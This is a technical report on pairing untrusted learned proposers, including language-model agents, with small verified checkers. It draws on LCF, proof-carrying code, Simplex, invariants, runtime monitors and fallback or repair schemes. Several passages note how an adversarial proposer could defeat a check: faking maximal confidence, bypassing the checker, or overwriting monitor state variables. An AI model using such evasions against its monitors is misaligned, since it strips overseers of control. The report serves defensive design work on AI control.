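# Learned proposers with verified checkers: what a small formal checker can guarantee about an untrusted model

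## The design and its origins

A learned proposer with a verified checker is a design for systems that include a component nobody can guarantee. This component, the proposer, is a neural-network policy, a planner or a large language model that suggests an action, a plan, a belief or a change to the system. A much smaller program, the checker, tests each suggestion against rules people wrote in advance, and only suggestions that pass take effect. The designers guarantee nothing about the proposer, so any guarantee about the whole system depends on the checker and the things it relies on. Logicians and engineers arrived at this design several times, long before anyone considered using a language model as the proposer.

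A language model could help manage a home battery that stores at most 10 kilowatt-hours. Every hour, the model reads the weather forecast, the electricity price and the charge level, and proposes how much energy to add or remove. If the battery holds 9 kilowatt-hours and the model proposes adding 2, the checker calculates a total of 11 and rejects the proposal. It may then substitute the nearest permissible action, adding 1 (a repair), hand over to a simple charging rule that engineers verified separately (a fallback), or refuse and leave the battery idle. The controller carries out the result and writes a log line recording the charge level, the proposal, the verdict and the action executed. The sequence of these hourly lines is the trace.

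The check is small. Its invariant, a condition that must hold at every moment, is that the charge stays between 0 and 10. Its transition model, which predicts the result of an action, adds the energy supplied to the old charge to get the new one. Together they yield an obligation, the exact statement that must be true for this proposal to pass. Here the obligation is 0 ≤ 9 + 2 ≤ 10, which is false, so the proposal fails. None of this depends on the language model, so the owner can replace the model without changing the check. A proposal to charge at the day's highest price can still pass, because the check doesn't consider price. The check also relies on the meter, and if the reading is wrong, the charge it computes will differ from the battery's actual charge.

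Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents*, ran a loop of this kind on a battery-management problem with household electricity data. When a language model with 12 billion parameters controlled the battery directly, it broke the constraints in 98% of episodes. With the checker in place, no violating action took effect. They also tried an adversary with access to the checker, the dynamics and the costs, which replanned at every step to cause as many violations as possible. It caused none, but the system fell back on its trusted solver at every step and lost the entire speedup that the proposer was meant to provide.

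These zeros follow from a two-line proof. The controller applies a proposed action only if the checker admits it, and otherwise applies a fallback that the checker has also admitted. The proof assumes that the checker is exact and that an admissible fallback always exists. Given those assumptions, the experiment mainly confirms that the program implements the proof correctly, and the interesting question is how often the assumptions hold.

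### Why the division can pay

A good answer is often hard to find but easy to recognise. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates this with sorting. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify, and a slow one, bubble sort, that they have verified. They let the fast program rearrange the list only through a small verified component that cannot add, delete or alter items. When the fast program finishes, one pass through the list shows whether it is in order. If the result is wrong or late, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The combination sorts correctly whatever the fast program does, and Sha points out that a human could take the fast program's place.

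An easy check is useful only if it covers everything its users mean by a right answer. A checker for a sorting program, for example, must confirm that no items were added or deleted, as well as that the list is in order. If it tested only for order, it would accept an empty list as the sorted version of any input.

Checking that a list is sorted takes only modestly less computing time than sorting it, and the main benefit is that nobody has to write a proof about the fast program. For mathematical proofs, the difference in time is large. In a 1996 experiment, described below, a theorem prover needed 5 to 10 seconds to find proofs that a checker validated in 1 to 3 milliseconds. No procedure can correctly decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it has a proof, but a program can check a finished proof mechanically.

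*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) gives a theorem that lets engineers retrain, update or swap a learned proposer without reopening the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe. A poor proposer then leads to abstentions and fallbacks rather than safety violations. But the theorem holds only if every proposal goes through the checker. If the proposer can write directly to the actuator with probability p, the probability of a violation is at least p times the rate at which it picks unsafe actions. Waiving the check when the proposer reports high confidence is just as bad, since an adversarial proposer can report maximal confidence every time.

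### Soundness, completeness and the trusted computing base

A specification formally states what is wanted or forbidden. A checker is sound if it never accepts a proposal that breaks the rule it checks, and complete if it never rejects a proposal that follows the rule. Either property is trivial to get alone, because a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Safety depends on soundness. Incompleteness makes a checker less useful, but engineers often accept it on purpose, for instance by stopping the battery at 9.5 kilowatt-hours because the meter may be off by half a kilowatt-hour. Both properties are relative to the rule as written, so a sound checker can enforce a bad specification.

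The trusted computing base is all the software and hardware that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. For the battery, it includes the checker's code, the compiler that translated it, the processor, the meter, the fallback rule and whatever stops the language model from commanding the battery directly. The kernel is the smallest part of the checker whose correctness everything else depends on. It may be only a few pages long while the trusted computing base is many times larger, so a small kernel does not imply a small trusted computing base.

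The phrase "verified checker" can mean a checker that tests proposals, or one whose own code has also been proved to meet its specification. Without such a proof, an accepted proposal has passed only the test as programmed. If the programmer wrote "less than 100" instead of "less than 10", acceptance shows only that a value is below 100. A proof about the code removes that risk, but users must still trust the specification, the hardware and usually the compiler. In many real systems, the designers have proved the method correct on paper but rely on careful reading to check the program that implements it.

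### LCF: only the kernel can make a theorem

The computer scientist Robin Milner had written an automatic theorem prover in Swansea and found that it could prove very little. At Stanford in 1972 he built an interactive system instead, called LCF after the Logic for Computable Functions. The user stated a goal and issued commands that split it into subgoals, until each was simple enough for the machine to prove. *From LCF to HOL*, a history by Milner's later collaborator Gordon, records that large proofs filled the computer's memory and that users could not easily add commands of their own.

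Letting users write commands would fix the second defect, but a faulty command might mark a false statement as proved. Gordon (2015) notes in *Tactics for mechanized reasoning* that users of the Stanford system had to trust the implementation even with the built-in commands.

Milner solved this problem in a successor system, which he began at Edinburgh around 1973. He and his colleagues designed a programming language, ML, and made "theorem" a protected type of data in it. Programs can obtain theorems only from the axioms or by applying the logic's rules of inference. An ordinary formula has a different type, so the language's type checker rejects any program that uses one as a theorem.

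Users then write proof strategies, which Milner called tactics. A tactic takes a goal and returns a list of subgoals and a procedure that turns theorems settling the subgoals into a theorem settling the goal. A badly written tactic may suggest useless subgoals, or its procedure may fail or return the wrong theorem, but it cannot produce a non-theorem. *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years Later)* (Paulson, 2012) quotes this guarantee from the preface to the 1979 book on the system: "all values of type thm must be theorems".

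In this report's terms, the tactic is the proposer and the inference rules are the kernel. The trusted computing base also includes the implementation of ML, because the protection of the theorem type depends on it. The design also solved the memory problem, because the system could perform the steps of a proof without storing them. Gordon compares this to a lecturer wiping a small blackboard to make room. LCF therefore gives its guarantee without keeping a trace, but anyone who wants to recheck a result has to run the proof again.

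The approach is slower because even clever algorithms must ultimately work through the primitive rules. In 2015 Gordon wrote that whether the assurance justified the slowdown had been debated for at least twenty years without a definite resolution. He also observed that descendants of LCF underlie many and perhaps most proof assistants. A small kernel can still be wrong, and early users of HOL, a descendant of LCF, discovered errors in its rules for definitions.

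### Proof-carrying code: the supplier brings the proof

In LCF the proposer and the kernel run inside one system. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, dealt with code from an untrusted source. The "kernel" in their title is the privileged core of an operating system. Their example was the packet filter, a short routine that an application installs to inspect each incoming network packet and decide whether the application should receive it. A filter runs fastest inside the operating system, where one stray write can corrupt the rest of the system.

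Their operating system publishes a safety policy. A filter may read only the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, and may write only to the scratch area. It may branch only forwards, which rules out endless loops, and it must leave certain processor registers alone. The supplier's tools then work backwards through the machine code and build up a formula. Each instruction that loads from memory contributes the condition that its address is readable, and each store contributes the condition that its address is writable. The result is the obligation, which Necula and Lee call the safety predicate:

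For all register values and memory contents: Pre ⇒ VC₀

Here Pre is what the operating system guarantees when it calls the filter, such as a valid packet address and a packet length of at least 64 bytes. VC₀ is the condition built up by working backward through the code to the first instruction. A theorem prover searches for a proof, and the supplier ships the proof with the code as a certificate, which is data that makes the check easy.

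When the code arrives, the operating system computes the safety predicate from it rather than trusting the supplier's version, then checks that the enclosed proof proves that predicate. The scheme therefore needs no signatures or trusted authorities. If someone alters the code, the predicate will normally change and the old proof will no longer prove it. If the altered code still comes with a valid proof, it is safe. A digital signature establishes only where code came from, so an unsafe program can carry one too.

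Necula and Lee wrote four packet filters of 8 to 47 instructions. Their proof checker was about five pages of C. Once loaded, the filters needed no further checks and ran about ten times faster than filters under the standard interpreter of the time. For one filter, the time saved made up for the time spent on validation after 1,200 packets, roughly a second of traffic on their network.

The accompanying theorem guarantees that certified code, run on an abstract model of the processor, never makes a forbidden memory access. The theorem covers the method, but the checker's five pages of C and the match between the abstract model and the actual chip have to be verified some other way. Memory safety also does not make code useful, since a filter that selects all the wrong packets would still pass. The hard work moves to producing the proof. For a routine with a loop, Necula and Lee had to write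 the loop's invariant by hand, and they regarded the automatic generation of proofs as a serious obstacle to wide use.

### Simplex: a simple controller behind a complex one

An operating system can reject a packet filter and carry on without it, but a machine in motion keeps moving even if its controller rejects a command. Simplex, an architecture for industrial control systems, grew out of this problem. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) started from factories that kept outdated control software because a faulty upgrade could stop the line. The usual protection, several identical computers that vote, did not help with upgrades, because the majority's output prevails even when the majority is running a faulty upgrade or an outdated version.

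Sha and his co-authors therefore allowed controllers to behave differently as long as each satisfied the same constraints. They divided the physical plant's states into operational states, mishap states, which involve damage or injury, and hazardous states, which are neither. A safety specification is a predicate that excludes the mishap states. Where the plant needs such protection, the new controller communicates with the plant only through a trusted safety unit, which can take over with a simple controller of its own. To demonstrate the design, they balanced an inverted pendulum with a personal computer and invited the audience to insert arbitrary bugs in the control software while it ran. They reported that the audience could improve the control but not degrade it. Seto, Krogh and colleagues later applied the architecture to a semiconductor manufacturing process in *The simplex architecture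 for safe on-line control system upgrades* (1998).

Control is harder to check than sorting because there may be no way to tell whether a single command from a complex controller is correct. Sha's checker instead answers an easier question, whether the resulting state would still lie within the margin of stability. It rejects any command that might lead outside that margin and accepts every other command without establishing that it is correct.

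His practical example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a secondary controller can handle. The secondary controller uses Boeing 747 control laws, which have more than 25 years of service behind them. That record is good evidence but not a proof, so a guarantee that relies on such a fallback is only as strong as the record.

### Actions, beliefs and changes to the system

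The three ancestors also differ in what the proposer submits, and therefore in what the checker can guarantee. For a single action, the checker can establish that the next state satisfies the invariant, provided it has the correct present state and transition model. Zhou and colleagues check a plan, which is a sequence of actions, by simulating it step by step and stopping at the first unsafe transition. The further ahead the plan runs, the more the verdict depends on predicted rather than measured states.

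Beliefs are harder to check. An LCF theorem is in effect a belief that the kernel has shown to follow from the axioms. For a belief about the world, such as that a certain valve is closed, a checker can test whether it follows from other accepted statements or conflicts with the recorded observations. A false belief that fits all the records will pass. The checker guarantees that a belief is consistent with the records or follows from its premises, which guarantees truth only if the premises are true.

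When a proposal changes the system, it keeps acting after the check, in situations nobody has yet seen, so the proof must cover all of them. Necula and Lee's formula covers every possible content of registers and memory. They could prove it because a packet filter is short and has no loops, but a retrained neural network lacks that simplicity.

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a checker that explores every reachable state of a small model of the system's coordination logic, including the rules that a permission token works only once and that no action follows a supervisor's order to pause. The checker also replays recorded traces through the model and blocks the release if the model rejects any of them, which helps keep the model consistent with the running code. The check is exhaustive for a model of this size, but it does not cover the learned scoring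 function, whose behaviour the model does not describe.

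## How a proposal is checked against an invariant

The check on the home battery needed only one inequality because the transition model predicted a single new charge level. Most systems are less predictable. If the charger delivers between 90% and 110% of the energy requested, a proposal to add 1 kilowatt-hour to a battery holding 9 could leave it with anywhere from 9.9 to 10.1. The checker has to reject the proposal because a charge above 10 would break the invariant, even though the battery might well end up below 10.

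### The obligation for a single step

Write s for the present state, a for the proposed action and C(s) for the statement that the invariant holds in state s. The transition model is a relation D, where D(s, a, s′) means that action a, taken in state s, can lead to state s′. The obligation has two parts:

For every s′, if D(s, a, s′) then C(s′).

There is at least one s′ such that D(s, a, s′).

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) uses this pair of conditions in a design for language-model agents. The design counts every state the system passes through during an action as an outcome, so an action that breaks the rule fails even if it restores the rule before finishing.

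The existence condition is needed because any statement about all members of an empty set is true. Suppose the engineers modelled the charger only for requests of up to 5 kilowatt-hours, and the proposer outputs a request for 50. The model contains no outcomes for that request, and therefore no bad ones, so the condition on outcomes holds. Without the existence condition, the checker would approve an action that its model does not cover.

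A model can also include some outcomes but omit the dangerous ones, a mistake the existence condition does not catch. Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015) built such a model on purpose in *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*, a guide to a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion. They modeled a cruise control that must never exceed a set speed, but their equations of motion applied only up to that speed. The controller could be proved safe, but so could one that always accelerates, because the model had no state in which the car goes too fast. Once they let the motion continue above the set speed, the safety statement remained true for the good controller and became false for the faulty one.

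### Dijkstra's weakest precondition

The obligation is an instance of an idea from programming theory, the weakest precondition, which Dijkstra (1975) defined in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*. The weakest precondition of a program S for a condition R, written wp(S, R), is the condition that holds in exactly those starting states from which S must finish in a state satisfying R. It is "weakest" because it excludes no starting state from which success is certain.

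Substitution gives the weakest precondition for a program that assigns a new value to a variable. For the program "charge := charge + 2" and the condition 0 ≤ charge ≤ 10, replacing "charge" with "charge + 2" gives 0 ≤ charge + 2 ≤ 10, so the charge must be between −2 and 8 beforehand. The checker rejected the proposal to add 2 because the charge was 9, which is outside that range.

Dijkstra also required that wp(S, R) be false everywhere when no state can satisfy R, a rule he named the "Law of the Excluded Miracle". The existence condition in the obligation serves the same purpose, since a model with no outcomes would otherwise establish any R. Dijkstra requires the program to terminate, whereas Ciliberto and his co-authors require only that the model contain some state for the action, so an action that passes their check might still run forever.

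### Why a true invariant can be too weak

The checker enforces only C, and the most obvious choice of C often fails. For example, a car approaches a fixed obstacle at 20 metres per second, can brake at 5 m/s², and submits its next action to a checker every 0.5 seconds. The most obvious choice of C is the invariant that the gap to the obstacle stays above zero.

Suppose the gap is 52 metres and the proposer keeps suggesting that the car hold its speed. The car covers 10 metres every half-second, so the gap falls to 42, 32, 22, 12 and then 2 metres, and the checker correctly accepts each step. At 2 metres it rejects holding speed. It must also reject full braking, because the car would still cover 9.4 metres in the next half-second. No action passes, and even under full braking the car hits the obstacle at more than 19 metres per second.

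The crash was already unavoidable at 32 metres, since a car at this speed needs 40 metres to stop. The checker accepted the step that made it unavoidable two seconds before it first rejected anything. By then the car was in an inevitable collision state, which the paper *Inevitable collision states* defines as one from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the robot follows. A state is viable if some course of action keeps the system within the rule forever. The rule "gap above zero" holds throughout every safe drive, but it also admits states that are not viable.

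A better invariant has to account for stopping distance, which Quesel and his co-authors derive for a car approaching a stop sign. A car that brakes at rate b from speed v stops after v/b seconds. In t seconds of braking it covers vt − bt²/2, and setting t = v/b gives v²/(2b), which is 400/10 = 40 metres here. The new invariant is:

gap ≥ v²/(2b)

This invariant is inductive, meaning that whenever it holds, some allowed action keeps it true. Here that action is full braking. After t seconds of braking, the gap has shrunk by vt − bt²/2. The stopping distance has fallen from v²/(2b) to (v − bt)²/(2b), and expanding the square shows that it has shrunk by the same amount, so the car keeps whatever margin it had. A car that starts with no margin stops just touching the obstacle, so engineers add a buffer.

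For any other proposal, the checker works out where the car will be at the next check and whether it could still stop from there. With T for the time between checks and a for the proposed acceleration, the condition is:

gap ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b)

At a gap of 52 metres, a proposal to hold speed passes because the car travels 10 metres before the next check and then needs 40 to stop. A proposal to accelerate at 2 m/s² fails because the car would travel 10.25 metres, reach 21 m/s and need another 44.1 metres to stop, a total of 54.35 metres. Under any action short of full braking, the margin only shrinks between checks, so testing the end of the interval also covers every moment before it.

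Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, proved a fuller version, in which the obstacle is another car that may brake or accelerate at will. They assume that the controlled car brakes with the weakest force it can rely on and the car in front brakes with the strongest. The controller may run at irregular intervals of at most T seconds. If the obstacle is stationary and the length of the cars is ignored, their condition gives the same 50 and 54.35 metres. They treat a car that will stop before the next check as a separate case, because v + aT is then negative and the formula above would treat the car as reversing.

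The theorem covers trips of any length and any values of the parameters, provided the car starts in a state from which it can still stop. For example, no controller can keep a car from hitting a wall if it starts 32 metres away at 20 metres per second.

Ciliberto and his co-authors give the example of an agent that runs cloud computing jobs within a budget, where stopping the jobs takes time. Suppose the budget is 100 euros, the jobs cost 2 euros a minute and a shutdown takes 3 minutes. The rule "the bill is at most 100 euros" would allow a bill of 99 euros with the jobs still running, and the shutdown could then raise it to 105. Their invariant requires that the bill, plus the charging rate times the remaining shutdown time, not exceed the budget. This holds 6 euros in reserve, so the agent can spend up to 94 euros before the shutdown has to begin. During the shutdown, the reserve needed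 falls at least as fast as the bill rises, so the invariant still holds, just as a braking car's stopping distance falls along with the gap ahead of it.

### Why one step at a time is enough

If the first state satisfies an inductive invariant and every action that takes effect preserves it, then by induction every later state satisfies it too. Checking each action only one step ahead can therefore guarantee the invariant indefinitely.

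*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) states the requirements on an inductive invariant J as three implications:

A → J

J → [α]J

J → S

A describes the permitted starting states, and S is the safety requirement. The program α is one round of control followed by physical motion, and [α]J means that J holds after every possible run of α. For the car, A is the condition that the starting gap is at least the stopping distance, α is the checked choice of acceleration followed by up to half a second of driving, and S is the condition that the car does not hit the obstacle.

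The run-time check ensures that an accepted proposal preserves the invariant J, but engineers have to prove in advance that at least one available action will pass from every state in J. Without that proof, the system may reach a state like the 2-metre gap, where the checker correctly rejects every action and the car still crashes.

The term v²/(2b) gives the correct stopping distance at every speed, so the checker doesn't need to simulate braking. If a designer kept the weak rule "gap above zero", the checker would have to simulate far enough ahead to see whether the car could still avoid a collision. At 20 metres per second the car takes 4 seconds to stop, so the checker would need eight half-second steps. At 40 metres per second it would need sixteen, and any fixed number of steps is too few for a fast enough car. The formula covers an unlimited horizon, which Prebet and his co-authors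 count as a major advantage of this kind of reasoning over many analyses that compute which states a system can reach.

Most of the verification can happen before the system runs. ModelPlex derives run-time checks from completed proofs, and *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study of safety rules for self-driving cars, explains which parts happen offline and which at run time. The offline proof shows that every state the model can reach from an acceptable start is safe. At run time, the monitor tests whether the model permits a transition from one measured state to the next. If it does, the safety proof also covers the new state.

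A monitor checks each proposal. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines it as a function that takes a state and an action and returns true or false. Prebet and his co-authors give the example of a toy car whose controller sets the velocity directly and must keep the position p above zero. The monitor tests whether p + Tv, the position after time T at the new velocity v, is above zero. It also tests that the controller has not changed p, because otherwise the controller could make any velocity pass by overwriting it.

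The monitor must be derived from the verified model because a computer cannot run that model quickly. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) explains that such models contain differential equations and choices deliberately left open. Its monitor for a moving robot permits any acceleration within the physical limits while the robot is a safe distance from obstacles, and only braking otherwise. The monitor must run before a command reaches the motors, because afterwards it is too late to replace the command.

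### Safety and liveness

Some rules cannot be enforced by any check of this kind. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out the limit for monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when its next step would break the rule. Such a monitor has a record of what the program has done, but no information about what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

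Schneider derived three requirements for a rule to be enforceable by a monitor that can only halt the program. Whether an execution breaks the rule must depend on that execution alone. If an execution breaks the rule, it must do so after a finite number of steps. No later step may make up for a violation, because the program might stop before it gets there. Rules that meet all three requirements are safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens. A rule that something good must eventually happen is a liveness property, and such a monitor cannot enforce it.

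Access control is a safety property, since the violation occurs at the moment someone performs a forbidden operation. "Nobody waits forever for the printer" is a liveness property. However long a user has waited, the printer might still become free, so the monitor can never detect a violation. A ban on leaking secrets can't be checked from a single execution, because whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the program would have printed had the secret been different.

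In Schneider's example from commerce, a monitor can ensure that a seller who has taken a customer's money does nothing except deliver the service. It cannot ensure delivery, because the seller can comply by doing nothing. Likewise, a halting checker can guarantee that the battery never overcharges, but not that it ever charges. Edit automata, which are monitors that can insert or suppress actions as well as halt, can enforce some properties beyond safety.

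Some safety properties cannot be enforced by halting the program. "Nobody waits more than 30 seconds" is a safety property because a violation occurs at a definite instant, but the 30 seconds still run out after the program halts. Halting would enforce the rule if it counted execution steps instead of seconds.

A moving car presents the same difficulty. "Gap above zero" is a safety property, but halting the car's software leaves the car rolling towards the wall. Engineers therefore enforce the stronger, inductive invariant, so that the checker intervenes while braking can still prevent a collision. The checker must also be able to apply the brakes, not just switch off the controller.

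Halting monitors are easy to combine because, as Schneider notes, several running together enforce all their rules at once. Inductive invariants are harder to combine because each may depend on a different escape action. In Prebet et al.'s model, the controlled car escapes a car in front by braking and a car behind by accelerating, and Prebet et al. prove the two cases separately. With one car close in front and another close behind, both invariants can hold even though no single acceleration preserves both. Engineers then have to find one invariant for the whole situation and prove that a single action preserves all of it.

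### Rules about the past

An invariant is a condition on the current state, but many rules concern what happened earlier. Schneider's example is a program that must not send messages once it has read a file. The program's current memory may not show whether it has read one.

Schneider's solution is a small automaton with two states, "no file read" and "file read". It starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" at the first read. It has no transition for sending a message from "file read", so the monitor halts the program if it tries to send one. The same method works for any transition model if the state includes a yes-or-no variable that every read sets to yes, and sending is permitted only while the variable is no. The rule then depends only on the current state, so the one-step obligation applies unchanged. Ciliberto et al. also treat history this way, and Basin et al. (2012) count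 history-dependent access rules among those that Schneider's monitors can enforce.

To enforce a rule that allows the battery at most two full discharges a day, the monitor must store a counter and the date. Some rules need more memory. Schneider mentions that the monitor has to store a number that may grow without limit if a variable must always equal the sum of its earlier values. He saw no sign that practical security policies need much storage.

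The proposer must not be able to change the added variables. Otherwise, its program could read the file, reset the "file read" variable and then send the message.

### Tests that finish at once and tests that need a proof

A program can decide whether the car's condition holds with a few multiplications and one comparison. Logicians call a condition decidable if some program always returns the correct yes or no. A checker in a control loop must also return its answer before the next action is due.

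A proof done once in advance can sometimes replace a slow test with a fast one. Dijkstra's example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two positive numbers X and Y. The program copies them into variables x and y and repeatedly subtracts the smaller from the larger. Its invariant is that x and y stay positive and keep the same greatest common divisor as X and Y. Testing this directly at every step would mean computing the greatest common divisor, which is the problem the program is meant to solve. But x − y and y always have the same greatest common divisor as x and y. Once this is proved, the only test needed before subtracting y from x is whether x is greater than y.

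Other obligations, such as the packet-filter formula in proof-carrying code, cannot be handled this way and need a proof each time. In the most general case, no program can decide every obligation correctly. Ciliberto and his co-authors prove that the obligation is the most permissive sound check, given the model and the information available. So if the obligations are undecidable, every sound rule that a program can decide must reject some actions that satisfy them.

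The designer can use a simpler, stricter rule that rejects some safe actions. For a car with a top speed of 20 metres per second, "brake whenever the gap is under 60 metres" is sound and needs only one comparison, but it forbids holding speed at a gap of 52 metres, which is safe. A designer may prefer the simpler rule even where a program could decide the exact condition, because it is easier to get right.

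The alternative is to require a proof with each proposal, which the checker then only has to validate. This accepts more actions, but the world may change while the proof is being found. The proof must therefore cover every state the system could reach by the time the action runs, and a longer search means more states to cover. An agent booking a hotel room has time to wait for a proof, but a car with half a second between checks needs a formula.

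### Where invariants come from

Someone has to find the invariant before anything can check it. Dijkstra thought that parts of programming could become routine, but he wrote that a loop required "the invention" of an invariant. Deriving the invariant for the car took school physics and the insight that it should describe the states from which the car can still stop.

A failed proof can supply that insight. Quesel and his co-authors gave KeYmaera a deliberately flawed model, in which the car starts somewhere before the stop sign and may accelerate at any time. The proof attempt got stuck on a condition that the model did not guarantee, B ≥ v²/(2(S − p)), where B is the braking rate, v the car's speed, S the position of the sign and p the position of the car. Rearranged, the condition requires the distance to the sign to be at least v²/(2B), the same stopping distance as before. The tool also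 generated a counterexample, in which a car 23 metres before the sign and moving at 986 metres per second has passed it a tenth of a second later. The model did not rule out this unrealistic speed. KeYmaera can also find some simple invariants without help.

Reachability analysis computes the invariant instead of guessing it. It works backwards from the crash to find every state that leads there whatever the controller does. For the car at 20 metres per second, a gap under 9.4 metres means a crash within one half-second step, even with full braking. The threshold rises to 17.5 metres for two steps and 24.4 for three. It reaches 40 metres at eight steps and stops growing, because the car has then come to rest. The remaining states are exactly the viable ones, so the calculation finds the stopping distance without using the formula for it. A computer can do this completely for a small finite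 model. With continuous quantities it usually has to approximate, and the work grows steeply with the number of variables. Other road users make the analysis harder still, because it needs some bound on what they might do.

Engineers can also train a neural network to mark out the safe states, which gives a candidate invariant. A verifier then tries to prove the three implications for the candidate, and any counterexample it finds becomes new training data. The network is again the proposer and the verifier the checker, but here the proposal is an invariant. The proof has to cover every state, because a candidate that does well on sampled states can still fail in rare cases.

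Prebet and his co-authors proved an invariant and then tested a trained driving network against it. If the network had, in every state in the invariant, chosen an action that passed the monitor, it could have driven without any run-time check. But a 3.6-hour analysis found counterexamples, 538 of which ended in a crash in the simulator's default setting. In the counterexample they illustrate, braking would have prevented the collision.

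## Fallback and repair after a rejection

Whatever the controller does after the checker rejects a proposal, including nothing, must preserve the invariant, just as an accepted proposal does. Doing nothing is enough for an idle battery, but a moving car needs a fallback action.

The checker can refuse and report the reason, ask for another proposal, switch to a fallback, or repair the proposal. Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies*, describe similar options for learned components inside an operating system. Their monitors can log a violation with the inputs that led to it, replace the learned policy with the older hand-written one, start retraining, or shut down other tasks to free resources. Logging corrects nothing, so Saxena and colleagues reserve it for early warnings, such as inputs that drift away from the training data.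 Retraining comes too late for the decision at hand, and a malicious program could trigger it repeatedly.

Retrying after a rejection works best when the proposer supplies its alternatives in advance. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) let a learning agent rank several actions. The checker executes the first safe one and chooses an action itself only if none is safe. If the checker is exact, extra attempts only take time, but each one increases the chance that a fallible checker accepts something unsafe. A car with half a second between commands has time for few attempts, and it needs a fallback ready in case they all fail.

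### Switching to a fallback in time

In Simplex, that response is a simpler controller. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the switching rule in a form that makes the proof short. Let S be a set of safe states that the system never leaves while the fallback is in control. If x is the present state, u the proposed command and F(x, u) the state it leads to, the rule is:

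Execute u if F(x, u) is in S. Otherwise, execute the fallback's command.

The checker accepts a command only after testing that it leads to a state in S, and the fallback's command leads to one by the definition of S. A system that starts in S therefore stays there, by the same induction as before.

The rule tests the state after the proposed command because the fallback must still work from there, as in the braking car example. Alshiekh and his co-authors also give the example of a 100-litre water tank. To limit wear, its valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens, and it lets in up to 2 litres per second. Their checker forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, since 6 more litres could flow in before the valve may close.

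For the car, S has a simple formula, but for many machines nobody can write one down. The checker can instead use the model to simulate the fallback from F(x, u), and accept u only if the path breaks no constraint and ends somewhere the system can stay safely, such as at rest. This takes more computation at run time, and Hobbs and colleagues note that longer predictions are more sensitive to noise.

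Simulation also lets the system use an unverified fallback, because the checker tests each escape path before the system relies on it. If the fallback later fails to find a new path, the system follows the last one that passed. A neural network could therefore propose the escape path as well as the action, provided the simulation model predicts the path correctly.

A fallback should also not fail for the same reason as the controller it replaces. *GURU* (2026), which puts a rules engine between learned agents and validated solvers, cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants. The main concern there is a software fault present in every identical copy, and the established defence is to use backups with a different design.

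The designer must also decide when the proposer gets control back. The decision module in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) switches back once the system is safe and stable. If it switches back too readily, the two controllers alternate. For example, the car from the previous section might be moving at 20 metres per second with a gap of 52 metres, while the proposer always asks to accelerate at 2 m/s². The fallback brakes fully for one second, the checker then accepts half a second of acceleration, and full braking follows again. This can wear out actuators and is unpleasant for passengers. Engineers can prevent it by keeping the fallback in control until a separate release condition holds.

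### The nearest permissible action

A repair changes the proposal only as much as the invariant requires. For the car at 52 metres, with half a second between checks and brakes that deliver 5 m/s², the condition from the previous section becomes:

50 + 2.125a + 0.025a² ≤ 52

The proposed acceleration of 2 m/s² fails because the car would need 54.35 metres in total to stop, and only 52 are available. The largest acceleration that passes is about 0.93 m/s². At that acceleration the car travels 10.12 metres before the next check, reaches 20.47 m/s and needs another 41.88 metres to stop, which uses all 52 metres.

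Simplex would have replaced the same proposal with full braking. The repair allows almost half the proposed acceleration, but it uses up the whole margin, so only full braking will pass at the next check, half a second later. Making the smallest change to one proposal can therefore force a large change to the next.

With several controls, such as steering and braking, the checker has to search for the nearest permissible combination. Control barrier functions make this search fast. The designer describes the safe states by a function h that is zero or more exactly when the state is safe. For the car, h is the gap minus the stopping distance. The system stays safe if h never falls while it is at zero. To avoid intervening only at the last instant, designers usually also limit how fast h may fall as it approaches zero:

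dh/dt ≥ −γh

The designer chooses the positive number γ, and a smaller value makes the checker intervene earlier. For many machines, the rate of change of the state depends linearly on the command u, and each condition of this kind then takes the form aᵢ(x)u + bᵢ(x) ≥ 0. Hobbs and her co-authors write the repair as a quadratic program, which means minimising a squared distance under linear constraints:

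Choose u to minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖²

subject to aᵢ(x)u + bᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every constraint i,

with u within the machine's physical limits.

A proposal that satisfies every constraint passes unchanged, because its distance from itself is zero. The guarantee holds only if satisfying the constraints keeps the system in the safe set and every state in that set has at least one command that satisfies them all. If two constraints conflict, the optimization problem has no solution and the system needs a fallback.

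For the car at 52 metres, h is 12 and the barrier condition is a ≤ 3γ − 5. With γ = 1 the car must brake at 2 m/s² or more, while γ = 2 allows it to accelerate at up to 1 m/s². Accelerating at 1 m/s² for half a second would leave the car 15 centimetres short of the distance it needs to stop. The barrier condition assumes that the controller adjusts its command continuously, so a controller that runs at intervals needs an extra margin.

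The program also measures nearness as numerical distance, which may have little to do with the proposer's goal. If an agent proposes to pay a 120-euro bill when the limit is 100 euros, the nearest permitted payment is 100 euros, which may be worse than paying nothing.

### Holding actions back and inserting new ones

Switching and repair go beyond the halting monitors that Schneider analysed, since they replace the rejected action with a different one. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker developed a general theory of such monitors, which they called edit automata. An edit automaton reads the program's actions one at a time and can pass an action on, suppress it or insert another. Its output must always obey the rule, and if the program already obeys the rule, the output must be equivalent to the program's original actions.

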